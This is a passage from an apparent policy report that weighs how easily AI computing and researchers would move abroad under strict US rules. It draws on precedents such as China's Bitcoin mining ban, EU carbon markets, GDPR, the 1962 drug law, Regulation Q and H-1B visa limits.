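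Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centers in July 2019, with no warning to the industry. They lifted the pause about a year later and replaced it with limits on growth and designated zones. In February 2022 the Dutch government imposed a nine-month national pause on the largest data centers, and later allowed them only in two areas in the north.

Meta abandoned a huge data center campus planned for the Dutch town of Zeewolde in July 2022, after opposition from residents and the Dutch senate. It had announced a campus in Talavera de la Reina, Spain, that March, when the Dutch plan was already in trouble. The timing suggests that the Spanish campus may have replaced the Dutch one, but Meta did not say so. If it was a replacement, the computing stayed inside the EU, under much the same data protection law and close to the same customers.

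### Singapore and Johor

Construction moved abroad when Singapore paused approvals of new data centers. The government began the pause in 2019 because data centers were using so much land and electricity. In 2020 they used about 7 percent of the country's electricity. The government ended the pause in early 2022 but remained very selective. In July 2023 it awarded four applicants a total of 80 megawatts, less than a tenth of the capacity of a single frontier AI site.

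Singapore is a city-state, so developers that could not build there had to look abroad. The nearest alternative was the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021. By 2024 it had well over a gigawatt, counting sites still under construction or planned, according to the market research firm DC Byte.

The distance between Singapore and Johor was hardly an obstacle. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a site 50 kilometers away adds roughly half a millisecond to a round trip. A bank in Singapore could use servers in Johor and notice no difference. Land and electricity were also cheaper in Johor.

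The pause was only one cause of Johor's growth, most of which came after Singapore had lifted it. Demand for AI computing began growing rapidly in 2023, and some of it came from Chinese developers avoiding American export controls. Singapore also kept its existing data centers, which had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, while new investment moved to Johor. The theory of relocation predicts this pattern for an industry with expensive plants.

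Host countries can also run short of electricity or become less willing to accept data centers, so a developer that leaves the United States to escape a moratorium may face another one abroad. Cedric Chehab, chief economist at the research firm BMI, says that data centers now take about 70 percent of Malaysia's new generating capacity, up from 20 percent a few years ago. Malaysia's government will approve new projects only after checking that there is enough electricity and water, according to *Google ще вложи 15 милиарда долара в Малайзия* on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. In October a regulator in Finland, which ranks third in the Carnegie model, ordered Google to stop work at two sites until it had completed environmental assessments.

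### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

The fastest relocation of computing on record followed China's ban on Bitcoin mining. Miners use specialized computers to compete at solving a numerical puzzle, and the winner of each round receives new coins. China's share of the world's mining power fell from about three-quarters in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, before the ban.

On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. Provincial governments then closed the mines. In June, Sichuan gave its power companies two days to cut off 26 of them. BIT Mining's facilities in Sichuan lost electricity on June 19, and two days later the company announced that it had delivered a first batch of 320 machines to Kazakhstan.

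The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of mining from the internet addresses of machines in several large mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their winnings.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

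The August shares overstate how much had moved by then. If China's 46 percent had disappeared and no machines had arrived in other countries, the American share would still have risen from 17 to 31 percent, and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 15 percent, because the world total would have shrunk.

Total mining worldwide is better evidence. It fell by 38 percent in June, recovered by about 20 percent over July and August, and returned to its old level around the end of 2021. By January 2022 the United States therefore had more than twice as much mining as before the ban. Some of that growth came from newly made machines, so Cambridge's figures cannot show exactly how many machines were moved out of China. But a large part of the industry clearly found new sites within about six months.

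China's recorded share of Bitcoin mining jumped from zero in August 2021 to 22 percent in September. Nobody could have shipped that many machines back in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it likely that many miners had never stopped, and had hidden behind foreign internet addresses until they felt safer. If so, even an outright ban by an authoritarian government did not remove the whole industry, and the exodus was smaller than it first appeared.

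Kazakhstan did not keep its gains either. The miners who moved there strained its electricity grid, and in January 2022 the grid operator cut off power to miners during a shortage.

### How far AI clusters resemble mining machines

The two industries don't differ clearly in total power use. China's miners drew several gigawatts in the spring of 2021, more than any AI site does today. But they could split that load among thousands of small sites, anywhere with a spare warehouse and a power line.

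A popular mining machine of the time weighed about 15 kilograms, drew a little over three kilowatts and cooled itself with fans. One of Nvidia's racks with 72 processors weighs well over a ton, draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. It costs about $3 million, compared with roughly $10,000 for the mining machine. A truck can carry either one, but the AI rack can't be used until someone has built a suitable data center for it. In the Carnegie model, that takes about two years in the UAE and longer in most other countries.

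Networking makes the difference larger. Mining machines work independently and exchange very little data, so a mine can run on an ordinary internet connection and restart one shelf at a time. Chips that train a frontier model constantly exchange intermediate results through thousands of fast cables, so a developer could not split Colossus 2 evenly among a hundred warehouses and expect to train the same model at close to the same speed.

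Miners also did not need permission from the countries that received them, and the United States did little to obstruct imports of mining machines. An AI developer leaving the United States would need an American export licence to send its best chips to many of the places it might go. It could not easily hide where it went, since Epoch AI tracks sites of this size from satellite images.

Bitcoin miners earn the same reward in Texas as in Sichuan, and AI training depends about as little on where the customers are. A site that serves American users is harder to move abroad, because its operator has contracts and privacy obligations to consider and the move would interrupt its revenue.

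Miners also had an unusually strong reason to move quickly. After the ban, they could not legally earn money from their machines in China. The Bitcoin network automatically makes its puzzle easier when machines drop out. In early July 2021 it did so by 28 percent, the largest cut in its history, which raised the earnings of every miner still running. An American developer facing a price ceiling or slow licensing could keep using its chips at home for a lower profit, so it would gain much less from a sudden move.

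AI work can move faster than mining in one way, because a developer can leave its chips behind and copy its code and data to rented machines in another country within days. The limit is how much suitable capacity it can rent. If 28 percent of the world's AI computing capacity was outside the United States at the end of 2025, that was about 5.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times the present size of Colossus 2. But those chips are spread over many sites and countries, and most already have users. A developer in a hurry could probably rent enough for smaller training runs, but a frontier run would have to wait for someone to build a site for it.

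## What happened in other industries under strict national rules

Most of the restrictions on data centers and Bitcoin mines came suddenly, and several ended within a year or two. A utility regime for AI firms would probably last much longer, so industries that have spent years or decades under strict national rules are useful comparisons. In most of them, only a small part of the activity moved abroad, with dollar banking the main exception.

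### American factories under the Clean Air Act

Since the early 1970s, the US government has compared the air in every county with national limits for several pollutants. In a county that exceeds a limit, factories that emit the pollutant must install expensive controls. Factories in the same industry face much lighter requirements in a county that meets the limit.

Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, used these differences to measure how regulation affected American multinationals. In response, they increased their assets abroad by 5.3 percent and their production there by 9 percent. An earlier version, Hanna (2006), in *U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI*, explains the method. It follows 2,235 firms from 1966 to 1999 and compares each firm with itself at times when more or fewer of its plants were under the strict rules. It also filters out anything that affected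 a whole industry in a given year, such as an oil shock.

The increase abroad equaled only about 0.6 percent of the multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries. Hanna found no sign that regulation made firms start producing abroad or enter additional countries. Firms, mostly large ones, seem to have expanded the foreign plants they already had. They did not favor developing countries, where environmental rules were usually weaker.

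A uniform federal rule could have a larger effect, because a firm under the Clean Air Act could also escape the strict rules by moving to a cleaner American county. The estimate also reflects firms that, on average, had only 6 percent of their plants in an industry under those rules. Hanna's model is linear, so it implies a shift about 17 times as large, or roughly 10 percent of domestic assets, for a firm with all its plants under them. Extrapolating that far is risky, but the 0.6 percent estimate is probably too low as a guide to a costly AI law that covered every American site.

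### Which industries were footloose

A rule can also move production abroad by helping foreign competitors, which would raise imports. Ederington and colleagues compared pollution-control costs with net imports (imports minus exports, as a share of American shipments) in 382 manufacturing industries between 1978 and 1992. When an industry's pollution-control costs rose 10 percent, its net imports rose about 0.4 percent on average, too little to distinguish from zero. In the most mobile industries, they rose 3.2 percent, eight times as much as in the least mobile ones.

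They measured mobility by the cost of shipping the product, the value of an industry's buildings and other structures relative to its sales, and how closely its firms cluster together. When the model included all three measures, only the one for structures had a statistically significant effect. This makes sense because a firm can move its machines abroad but not its buildings.

Once Ederington and colleagues accounted for how easily each industry could move, industries that spent a larger share of their costs on pollution control were no more sensitive to an increase in those costs. But pollution control averaged only about 1 percent of the cost of materials, so the study can't show how firms would respond to a rule that took half of their revenue.

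*Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four other studies of American trade, all of which also found that stricter American environmental policy increased net imports. It notes that these studies did not examine how or where foreign production changed. The extra imports could have come from American firms' own foreign plants or from foreign rivals.

### Multinationals under the European carbon market

Since 2005, the EU has required power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies can trade the permits, which gives emissions a price. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this price drove production out of Europe. It used data from 2007 to 2014 on 1,122 multinationals, 261 of which owned sites covered by the carbon market.

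If those 261 companies had moved production, Europe's share of their emissions should have fallen relative to its share of the other companies' emissions. It did not, even in the sectors that the European Commission considered most likely to leave. The results rule out a within-company leakage rate above 14 percent. This evidence is strong, but it concerns a mild rule. Permits cost only about €10 a ton on average, and governments gave many of them to vulnerable industries for free.

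*Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024) did find that some activity moved to Africa. It covers more than 1,500 multinationals with almost 16,000 African subsidiaries between 2010 and 2019. Some companies faced higher carbon prices than others because several European countries had added their own carbon taxes. When a company's exposure to those prices rose by one standard deviation, emissions around its African subsidiaries rose by more than 2 percent. The companies also invested less in Europe, while their worldwide investment stayed about the same.

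Both results could be right, because a 2 percent increase at African subsidiaries would be hard to see in a multinational's worldwide emissions. Känzig and colleagues also estimated emissions from maps of the area around each subsidiary, so their figures may include some pollution from nearby sources.

New investment seems to have moved more than existing production. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies of carbon markets around the world. They found a significant shift of investment, but no significant shift of emissions within companies and no significant effect on international trade in goods. The investment shift was stronger in industries that could relocate easily or needed less capital. Some of China's regional carbon markets drove investment away even though permits there averaged only $5 a ton. Part of that investment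 went to other Chinese regions.

The evidence on investment is mixed. Nicolas Koch, who studied German multinationals, told Clean Energy Wire that the carbon market had not led the vast majority of them to invest more abroad. He found a particularly small effect in energy-intensive sectors, where expensive plants make relocation costly. But *The pollution haven effect and investment leakage* studied the stricter phase of the market from 2013 to 2020 and found that investment did move outside the countries it covered. The way firms respond to a lenient first version of an AI law might therefore be a poor guide to how they would respond once the government tightened it.

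Forecasts have also varied much more than observed effects. Predicted leakage rates in the review ranged from below zero to 90 percent and averaged 27 percent. A precise prediction for AI deserves even more skepticism, because AI has no track record like that of carbon markets.

### Less computing in Europe after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts how firms collect, store and use personal data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) studies its effect on computing, using seven years of records from a large cloud provider. Two years after the law took effect, European firms stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing than comparable American firms, after adjusting for differences between the two groups before the law.

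Those large declines apparently happened because firms used less data, and they don't show that any computing moved abroad. The GDPR applies to firms established in the EU and to foreign firms that offer goods or services to people there, so a European shop would not have escaped the law by moving its data to Virginia. Demirer and colleagues found similar results when they left out firms that used several cloud providers, which makes it unlikely that the firms had moved their data elsewhere.

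The study excluded multinationals, which have the most opportunity to move work between countries, so we can't infer from it how a company like Google would respond. It does show that a fall in American AI training after a new law would not by itself prove that the training had moved abroad. To estimate leakage, researchers would also have to find extra training abroad that the law had caused.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 22 percent. Total production costs rose only about 0.1 percent in manufacturing and 0.6 percent in software, because data is a small part of most firms' costs. A similar increase in the cost of computing would raise an AI developer's total costs much more. But larger firms and those that relied more on computing had smaller cost increases under the GDPR, which suggests that the biggest AI developers might find compliance easier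 than smaller ones.

### Utility-style rules and broadband investment

The U.S. rules for internet providers are the closest to those proposed for AI. In February 2015, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) placed broadband under Title II of the Communications Act, the part of the law written for telephone companies. Providers could no longer block or slow lawful traffic, or charge websites for priority. The FCC chose not to regulate broadband prices or require companies to share their networks. It repealed the rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

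Broadband providers can't move their cables abroad, but the FCC's rules could still have made them build less. Economists disagree about whether that happened. Hal Singer, a critic of the rules, calculated that capital spending by 12 large providers was 5.6 percent lower in 2016 than in 2014. Free Press, an advocacy group that supported the rules, found that spending by publicly traded providers was 5 percent higher in the two years after the FCC's vote than in the two years before.

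Neither comparison shows what providers would have spent without the rules. For example, AT&T was finishing a large network upgrade at the time, so its spending would probably have fallen anyway. George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a think tank that opposed the rules, tried to estimate this by comparing telecommunications with other industries whose investment had followed a similar path. He concluded that the threat of Title II had cut investment by 20 to 30 percent. But he dated the threat from 2010, five years before the rules, and a different date or set of industries could change the result. Christopher Hooton, an economist at a trade group for internet companies, found no effect.

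The evidence from other countries is less favorable to the rules. Briglauer's *For the FCC, a Cautionary Tale of EU 'Open Internet' Rules* describes a study of 32 developed countries from 2000 to 2021, which found that net neutrality rules strongly reduced investment in fiber-optic networks. The study is more informative than a before-and-after comparison for one country, but governments that adopted the rules may also have differed from the others in ways that are hard to measure.

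A neutrality rule for AI could plausibly reduce investment, although the American evidence on Title II is inconclusive. Some of the lost investment might not move to another country. The broadband studies also don't measure the effect of price controls or forced separation of business lines, because the FCC imposed neither.

### Drug companies after 1962

American drug law is the closest precedent for requiring approval before a company releases an AI model. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set time. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of that year required the FDA's approval and made companies prove that new drugs worked. They also gave the agency more control over tests on people.

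The economist Sam Peltzman counted about 42 new drugs a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Patients elsewhere often got drugs sooner, which critics called the "drug lag". The pharmacologist William Wardell found that between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States.

The law probably caused only part of the decline, which had begun before Congress passed it. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found that the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and threefold in Britain. If the United States would have had the same decline as Britain anyway, American regulation at most halved the number of new drugs per unit of spending.

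Some research also moved abroad. Members of the American industry's trade association spent about 8 percent of their research money abroad in 1970 and 22 percent in 1980. Growing foreign sales may explain some of that increase. The companies kept their headquarters and most of their laboratories in the United States, where they still needed the FDA's approval to sell their drugs.

A separate rule gave American drug companies a stronger reason to build factories abroad. Until 1986, they generally could not export a new drug that the FDA had not approved. If Britain approved a drug first, the company had to make it outside the United States. An AI law could have the same effect if it barred developers from using American data centers to serve foreign customers until the United States approved the model. Congress could avoid this by requiring approval only for models offered to American customers.

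The drug lag later disappeared, although Congress kept the requirement to prove that drugs work. In 1992 it let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. A comparison of drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 found that nearly two-thirds of those approved both in the United States and in either Europe or Canada reached the American market first. In 2002 the Swiss company Novartis chose Cambridge, Massachusetts, for its global research headquarters. High American drug prices and nearby universities evidently mattered more to Novartis than a demanding regulator.

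### German biotechnology

West Germany's chemical companies were among the largest in the world in the 1980s, but they had trouble getting permission to use genetic engineering. Hoechst applied in 1984 to make insulin with genetically modified bacteria near Frankfurt. In November 1989, a court in the state of Hesse ruled that the authorities could not approve such plants without a specific law. Parliament passed one, which took effect in July 1990 and required lengthy procedures even for low-risk work. Hoechst did not begin regular production until 1998.

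During the dispute, BASF decided to put a major biotechnology research center in Massachusetts, and Bayer made its genetically engineered hemophilia treatment in Berkeley, California. The restrictions applied to production in Germany, so German patients could still buy genetically engineered insulin from foreign companies. This put German companies at a disadvantage in their own market.

American science also attracted German companies, although critics often blamed German law for the whole shift. Hoechst agreed in 1981, well before the court case, to give Massachusetts General Hospital about $70 million for research in molecular biology. Bayer had owned a company in Berkeley since 1974, so it had an obvious reason to produce there. The law also doesn't fully explain Hoechst's long delay, because the company had a legal route to approval from 1990.

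Germany simplified its genetic engineering law in 1993 and began a large competition for biotechnology funding in 1995. The number of German biotechnology companies grew from fewer than 100 in the mid-1990s to more than 300 in 2000, when Germany overtook Britain. Subsidies and a stock market boom contributed, so the simpler law doesn't explain all of the growth.

The new companies did not bring back the research that had already moved abroad. BASF's center in Massachusetts helped develop the arthritis drug Humira, which became the world's best-selling drug after BASF sold its drug business to the American company Abbott in 2001. Lawmakers can repeal a bad rule in a year, but a company that has spent ten years hiring people and building a research program abroad has little reason to move it back.

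### Dollar banking in London

American banks found it much easier to move. From the 1930s, a Federal Reserve rule called Regulation Q limited the interest that banks could pay on many deposits, but it did not cover dollar deposits at foreign branches. The rule was a form of price control, though it capped what banks paid for money and not what they charged borrowers. Banks also had to keep part of their American deposits in reserve, where they earned no interest.

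By the 1960s, a bank could pay depositors more for dollars in London than in the United States, then lend those dollars out. Dollar deposits held outside the United States became known as Eurodollars. The Bank for International Settlements estimated that the wider market in foreign-currency deposits, mostly dollars, grew from about $9 billion in 1964 to $57 billion in 1970. The number of American banks with foreign branches rose from eight in 1960 to 79 in 1970.

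The clearest evidence that Regulation Q mattered comes from 1969, when market interest rates rose well above its ceilings. Large depositors took their money out of American banks, which replaced some of it by borrowing from their own foreign branches. That borrowing more than doubled within a year, to around $15 billion. The Federal Reserve then imposed reserve requirements on it, and in 1970 removed the ceiling on some large deposits. By the end of 1971 the borrowing had fallen below $2 billion.

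American rules were only part of the reason a market in dollars grew in London. Soviet-bloc banks wanted to keep dollars where the US government could not easily seize them. In 1957 Britain restricted the use of pounds to finance trade between other countries, so London banks started using dollars. In July 1963 President Kennedy proposed a tax on foreign securities that Americans bought, about two weeks after bankers had arranged the first well-known Eurobond, for an Italian motorway company. Many histories still credit the tax with driving dollar bond sales to London.

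American banks moved mostly bookkeeping abroad. They kept their headquarters at home, and some recorded loans at branches in the Bahamas or the Cayman Islands that had almost no staff, while employees in New York made the decisions. In 1981 the Federal Reserve let banks keep separate accounts in the United States for foreign customers, free of reserve requirements and interest ceilings, and much of the Caribbean business came back. London remained the biggest center for international dollar banking because by then it had the traders, lawyers and customers that banks needed.

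### Cryptocurrency developers before 2025

American cryptocurrency companies complained for years that regulators were driving the industry abroad. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treated many digital tokens as unregistered securities and sued large exchanges, including Coinbase. The companies said the SEC had given them no practical way to register.

Electric Capital, an investment firm with a financial interest in the cryptocurrency industry, used public contributions to open-source software to estimate where the industry's developers live. It estimated that the American share fell from 38 percent in 2015 to 19 percent in 2024. People who wanted lighter rules often cited this decline as evidence that developers were leaving the country.

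But Electric Capital also estimated that the worldwide number of developers had grown by 39 percent a year since 2015. At that rate, the total grew about nineteenfold in nine years, so the number in the United States grew almost tenfold even as its share halved. The American share fell mainly because the industry grew faster elsewhere, especially in India. The American share of open-source developers in other fields fell too, so the SEC probably caused only part of the decline.

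Crypto companies more often withheld products from Americans than left the country. Many projects gave new tokens to users around the world but blocked people with American internet addresses. Coinbase's chief executive said in 2023 that the company might relocate, and it opened an exchange in Bermuda for foreign customers, but it stayed an American company. Since U.S. securities laws covered sales to Americans, a company that moved its office to Singapore would still have had to comply or give up its American customers.

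Some cryptocurrency activity returned soon after American policy changed. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opened a London office for its cryptocurrency business in 2023, then announced in January 2025 that it would close the office to concentrate on the United States. An office with a small staff is easy to close, so this is weak evidence that a large AI project would return as quickly.

### How AI compares

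The cases suggest comparing industries by how much the rule cost firms, how easily they could move the work, and whether they could escape the rule by leaving and still sell to customers at home.

| Industry and rule | Main cost of the rule | Ease of moving the work | Could firms avoid the rule and still sell at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories, Clean Air Act | About 2% of production costs | Low for most industries | Yes |
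| Factories, EU carbon market | About €10 per ton of emissions | Low for most industries | Yes, in the period studied |
| Ordinary firms, GDPR | 0.1 to 0.6% of production costs | High for data | No |
| Drugs, 1962 amendments | Expensive tests and years of delay | High for research, lower for factories | No |
| German biotechnology | Years of delay | High for new laboratories | Yes |
| Dollar banking, Regulation Q | Loss of large depositors when market rates rose | Very high | Partly |
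| Cryptocurrency, securities law | Lawsuits and no clear way to register | Very high | No |

A licensing review for AI data centers would cost about as much as American environmental rules. In the Carnegie model, a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt site $178 million. Spread over twelve years at the model's 6 percent interest rate, that is about $21 million a year, or 1 percent of the site's first-year revenue. A twelve-month delay would cost about 3 percent. Hanna estimates that complying with the environmental rules costs about 2 percent of production costs, or 12 percent of a multinational's profits. Her results are therefore a reasonable guide to the effects of a modest licensing rule, though AI firms may be able to move more easily than the manufacturers she studied.

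A strict price ceiling would cost firms far more than the rules in most of these studies did. Under the classic utility formula, the owner of a rack of AI chips might initially collect about 60 percent less than the market price. None of the factory studies measured a burden nearly that large, so the small effects they found are weak evidence that a ceiling covering only American sites would also have small effects.

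How mobile AI is depends on what counts as a structure. The building for a rack that initially earns $4.4 million a year costs about $240,000, or 5 percent of that revenue. Structures averaged 24 percent of yearly sales in the industries that Ederington and colleagues studied, so by this measure AI is very mobile. But if everything outside the rack counts, including power and cooling equipment, the cost rises to $1.5 million, or 34 percent of revenue, which makes AI less mobile than the average manufacturer. The second figure is probably more accurate for a firm leaving an existing site, since much of that equipment would be hard to reuse elsewhere. Even at 34 percent, these costs would do little to keep a firm from building a new site abroad.

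AI developers' dependence on American customers would matter mainly if the rules covered sales. A developer that needed approval before releasing a model in the United States would be in much the same position as a drug company after 1962. A licence that covered only training in the United States would be more like Germany's restrictions on genetic engineering, which did not apply to imported insulin.

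A price ceiling that covered only American data centers would be most like Regulation Q. The banks could respond within months because they already had branches in London and could move deposits by changing an entry in their accounts. AI firms would first need large sites abroad with enough power and chips, and these sites would usually take two years or more to build. Firms that already had such sites could move much faster.

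## Whether researchers and engineers would move

A firm that already has data centers abroad can move computing to them within months. Its staff are harder to move, because each person decides whether to go. But managers can shift research abroad without anyone emigrating by making new hires at a foreign office. Nobody has measured how AI researchers respond to rules on AI firms. The available evidence concerns researchers who moved, or thought about moving, for other reasons.

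### What researchers say about moving

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports the most detailed survey of AI researchers, conducted in the autumn of 2019. The survey went to people who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 524 of them (17 percent) completed it. Respondents listed the countries they thought they had more than a 25 percent chance of moving to within three years. Of those living outside the United States, 58 percent listed it. The corresponding shares were 35 percent for Britain and 28 percent for Canada. Of those already in the United States, 37 percent listed no country, a higher share than anywhere else.

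The other 63 percent thought a move abroad was a real possibility, which is weaker than planning to move. Respondents also chose which factors would matter to them in a move.

| Factor | Share who called it important |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate | 66% |
| Personal relations in the country | 60% |
| Ease of immigration, or incentives | 47% |
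| Immigration difficulties where they live now | 24% |

The list did not include rules on AI. Some respondents may have counted them under political climate, but they would probably matter more through their effect on professional opportunities. A price ceiling that shrank a developer's computing budget and salaries would make its American jobs less attractive, but a rule on equal treatment of customers would hardly affect a researcher's daily work.

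No newer survey of AI researchers seems to exist. The latest large surveys cover scientists in general, who had new reasons to leave after President Trump returned to office. In March 2025, 75 percent of more than 1,600 scientists in the United States said they were considering leaving the country, according to WVPE's *After Trump's reelection, these U.S. scientists found jobs in the U.K* (2026). Respondents chose to take part, so the unhappiest scientists were probably overrepresented. Applications for foreign jobs from scientists in the United States rose by nearly a third in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. This is better evidence than the survey, but applying for a job is still well short of moving.

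Even scientists who admire another country's research may not want to live there. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of *Nature* readers in which more than 60 percent expected China to produce the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8 percent said they would move there.

### Who has come and gone

Records of where researchers work show much less movement than the surveys suggest. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had a paper at NeurIPS, perhaps the field's top conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere, a loss of a little over 2 percent a year.

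These researchers had stronger reasons to leave than a licensing law would give them. They faced visa delays, suspicion of espionage and proposals to ban all Chinese students. China also had several companies at or near the frontier by 2025, so they could do similar work there in their own language. If so few left then, probably not many would leave over a rule that affected only their employer's prices or paperwork. But the sample is small, and established researchers may be more settled than students. A doctoral student quoted in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* guessed that 30 percent of the AI researchers around them went back to China.

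Departures may have increased recently. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) reports that recruiters counted more than 30 senior researchers who left the United States for China in the year to April 2026, up from fewer than ten the year before. Wu Yonghui went from Google DeepMind to ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu from OpenAI to Tencent. The researchers cited pay, American immigration policy and how quickly Chinese industry puts AI to use. InfoCom adds that regulatory obstacles often slow development in the United States. This is a rare hint that lighter rules attract researchers, but the article's examples are self-driving cars and industrial robots, and it does not separate the effect of rules from that of pay.

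Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) is the broadest count, covering more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025. It found that 34 percent worked in the United States and 41 percent in China, compared with 46 percent and 27 percent three years earlier.

Those figures mostly reflect growth in China rather than an exodus from the United States. The American share of cryptocurrency developers also fell while the number of American developers rose. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number working in the United States rose by about 60 percent. Of the researchers who took their first degree in the United States, 89 percent still worked there. Chinese-educated researchers in the United States outnumbered American-educated researchers in China by 30 to 1.

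The Carnegie count compares where people earned their first degree with where they work now, so it includes moves made many years ago. EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* warns that the effects of recent visa restrictions and research cuts may not be visible yet.

More recent data show that the United States has almost stopped gaining AI researchers from abroad. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks AI authors and inventors in countries other than China. For the United States, arrivals minus departures fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. These figures appear to be monthly averages, so the country gained about 312 researchers in 2025, compared with a total of 220,520 there.

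Stanford HAI summarizes this trend as an 89 percent drop since 2017 in the number of researchers and developers moving to the United States, including an 80 percent drop in the last year. If those percentages also describe net flow, more departures could explain part of the decline. The decline happened while the United States had no strict rules for AI firms. The countries with the lightest rules didn't gain many researchers either. Saudi Arabia, for example, had a net inflow of about three a month.

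### The visa fee and the research cuts

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad. The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers, and employers had previously paid a few thousand dollars to petition for one. The fee began too late in the year to explain much of the decline in 2025.

The fee put off nearly every employer it applied to. Financial Express' *Can Trump reinstate the $100,000 H-1B fee?* cites a Center for Immigration Studies count that only about 85 employers paid it between September 2025 and February 2026. But it probably mattered less to frontier developers than to start-ups. Spread over the six years an H-1B worker can normally stay, $100,000 is about $17,000 a year, little next to what those developers pay a senior researcher. TechTarget's *U.S. court block of H-1B visa fee adds to uncertainty* reports that companies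 froze hiring or changed their plans, and that smaller firms and nonprofits found the fee prohibitive. Advisers suggested that employers expand their offices abroad or let more people work remotely.

A federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas in June 2026 (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). In July an appeals court refused to restore it while the government appealed (National Law Review, *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds*, 2026). In September Trump extended the fee for another year, and a California judge then blocked its enforcement too (Mint, *Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle*). In early October employers did not have to pay the fee, but they could not be sure this would last.

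Cuts to research funding have pushed researchers who were already settled in the United States to leave. By one count, the administration has cut or frozen up to $174 billion in federal grants (UA.News' *Scientists are leaving the US over uncertainty about federal funding*). Siasat Daily's *Meet the researchers leaving US because of Trump's funding cuts* describes a marine scientist who moved from California to Helsinki for about $3 million in guaranteed funding over five years. Nobody has a national total of such moves, but new physics PhDs left the country in 2025 at the highest rate in 30 years.

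The cuts have little direct effect on frontier AI developers, which pay for research out of revenue and investment. The indirect effect could be larger, because universities train the people developers hire. Major research universities admitted 15 percent fewer doctoral students in the fall of 2026 than a year earlier. Immigration and funding policy have already changed where scientists work, while any pull from lighter AI rules is too small or too new to see in the data. A strict American law would add to these pressures and might have more effect on researchers who were already thinking of leaving.

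### What firms did when the United States refused visas

When an American firm can't hire a foreign engineer in the United States, it sometimes hires one abroad instead. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2019) measured how often this happens by combining visa records with confidential government surveys of 2,263 American multinationals.

An H-1B visa lets a company employ a foreigner with at least a bachelor's degree for three years and can be renewed once. In fiscal year 2004, the yearly limit on new visas for companies dropped from 195,000 to 65,000. Few firms had prepared for the cut, because the old limit had been too high to restrict hiring.

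Glennon ranked firms by how many of these workers they had sought in 2001, relative to their American workforce. Before 2004, employment at foreign offices followed similar trends in firms that relied heavily on the visa and firms that had not used it. Afterwards, it grew 27 percent more in the firms that relied heavily on the visa. Nearly all of the effect came from firms that had sought visas for at least 1.6 percent of their American staff. Those firms also became more likely to start research in a country where they had done none.

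Heavy users might have expanded abroad at the same time as the new limit for some other reason, so Glennon used a second test. In April 2007 and April 2008, the government received so many petitions in the first days that it chose among them by lottery, so which firms got their workers was random. A lottery shortfall equal to 1 percent of a firm's American staff raised the growth of its foreign employment by 12 to 16 percent, and the effect lasted at least five years.

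In the 2020 version of the paper, Glennon estimates that for every visa the government refused, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad and the most globalized firms hired 0.9. China, India and Canada gained the most jobs. Most H-1B workers come from India and China, so firms could hire similar people there. Canada is close to American headquarters and admits skilled immigrants more easily. Microsoft, for example, opened a development center near Vancouver in 2007 after complaining about American visa limits.

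The estimate of 0.9 suggests that Google and Microsoft, with their many foreign offices, could replace local hires with foreign ones almost one for one. Younger developers have fewer foreign offices to expand, so the average of 0.4 may fit them better. They may also have planned to hire abroad from the start, which Glennon's comparison of existing firms could not measure.

But a refused visa makes a particular person unavailable in the United States, so the firm has to employ that person abroad or not at all. Under a price ceiling or a licensing law, the firm could still hire the same person in San Francisco. Glennon's results therefore show how easily firms can shift research staff abroad, but not how much they would want to under such rules. The closest comparison is a limit on how fast capabilities grow that applied only to work done in the United States, because a firm that couldn't do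 that work at home would have much the same reason to staff a foreign office.

### Stem-cell scientists after 2001

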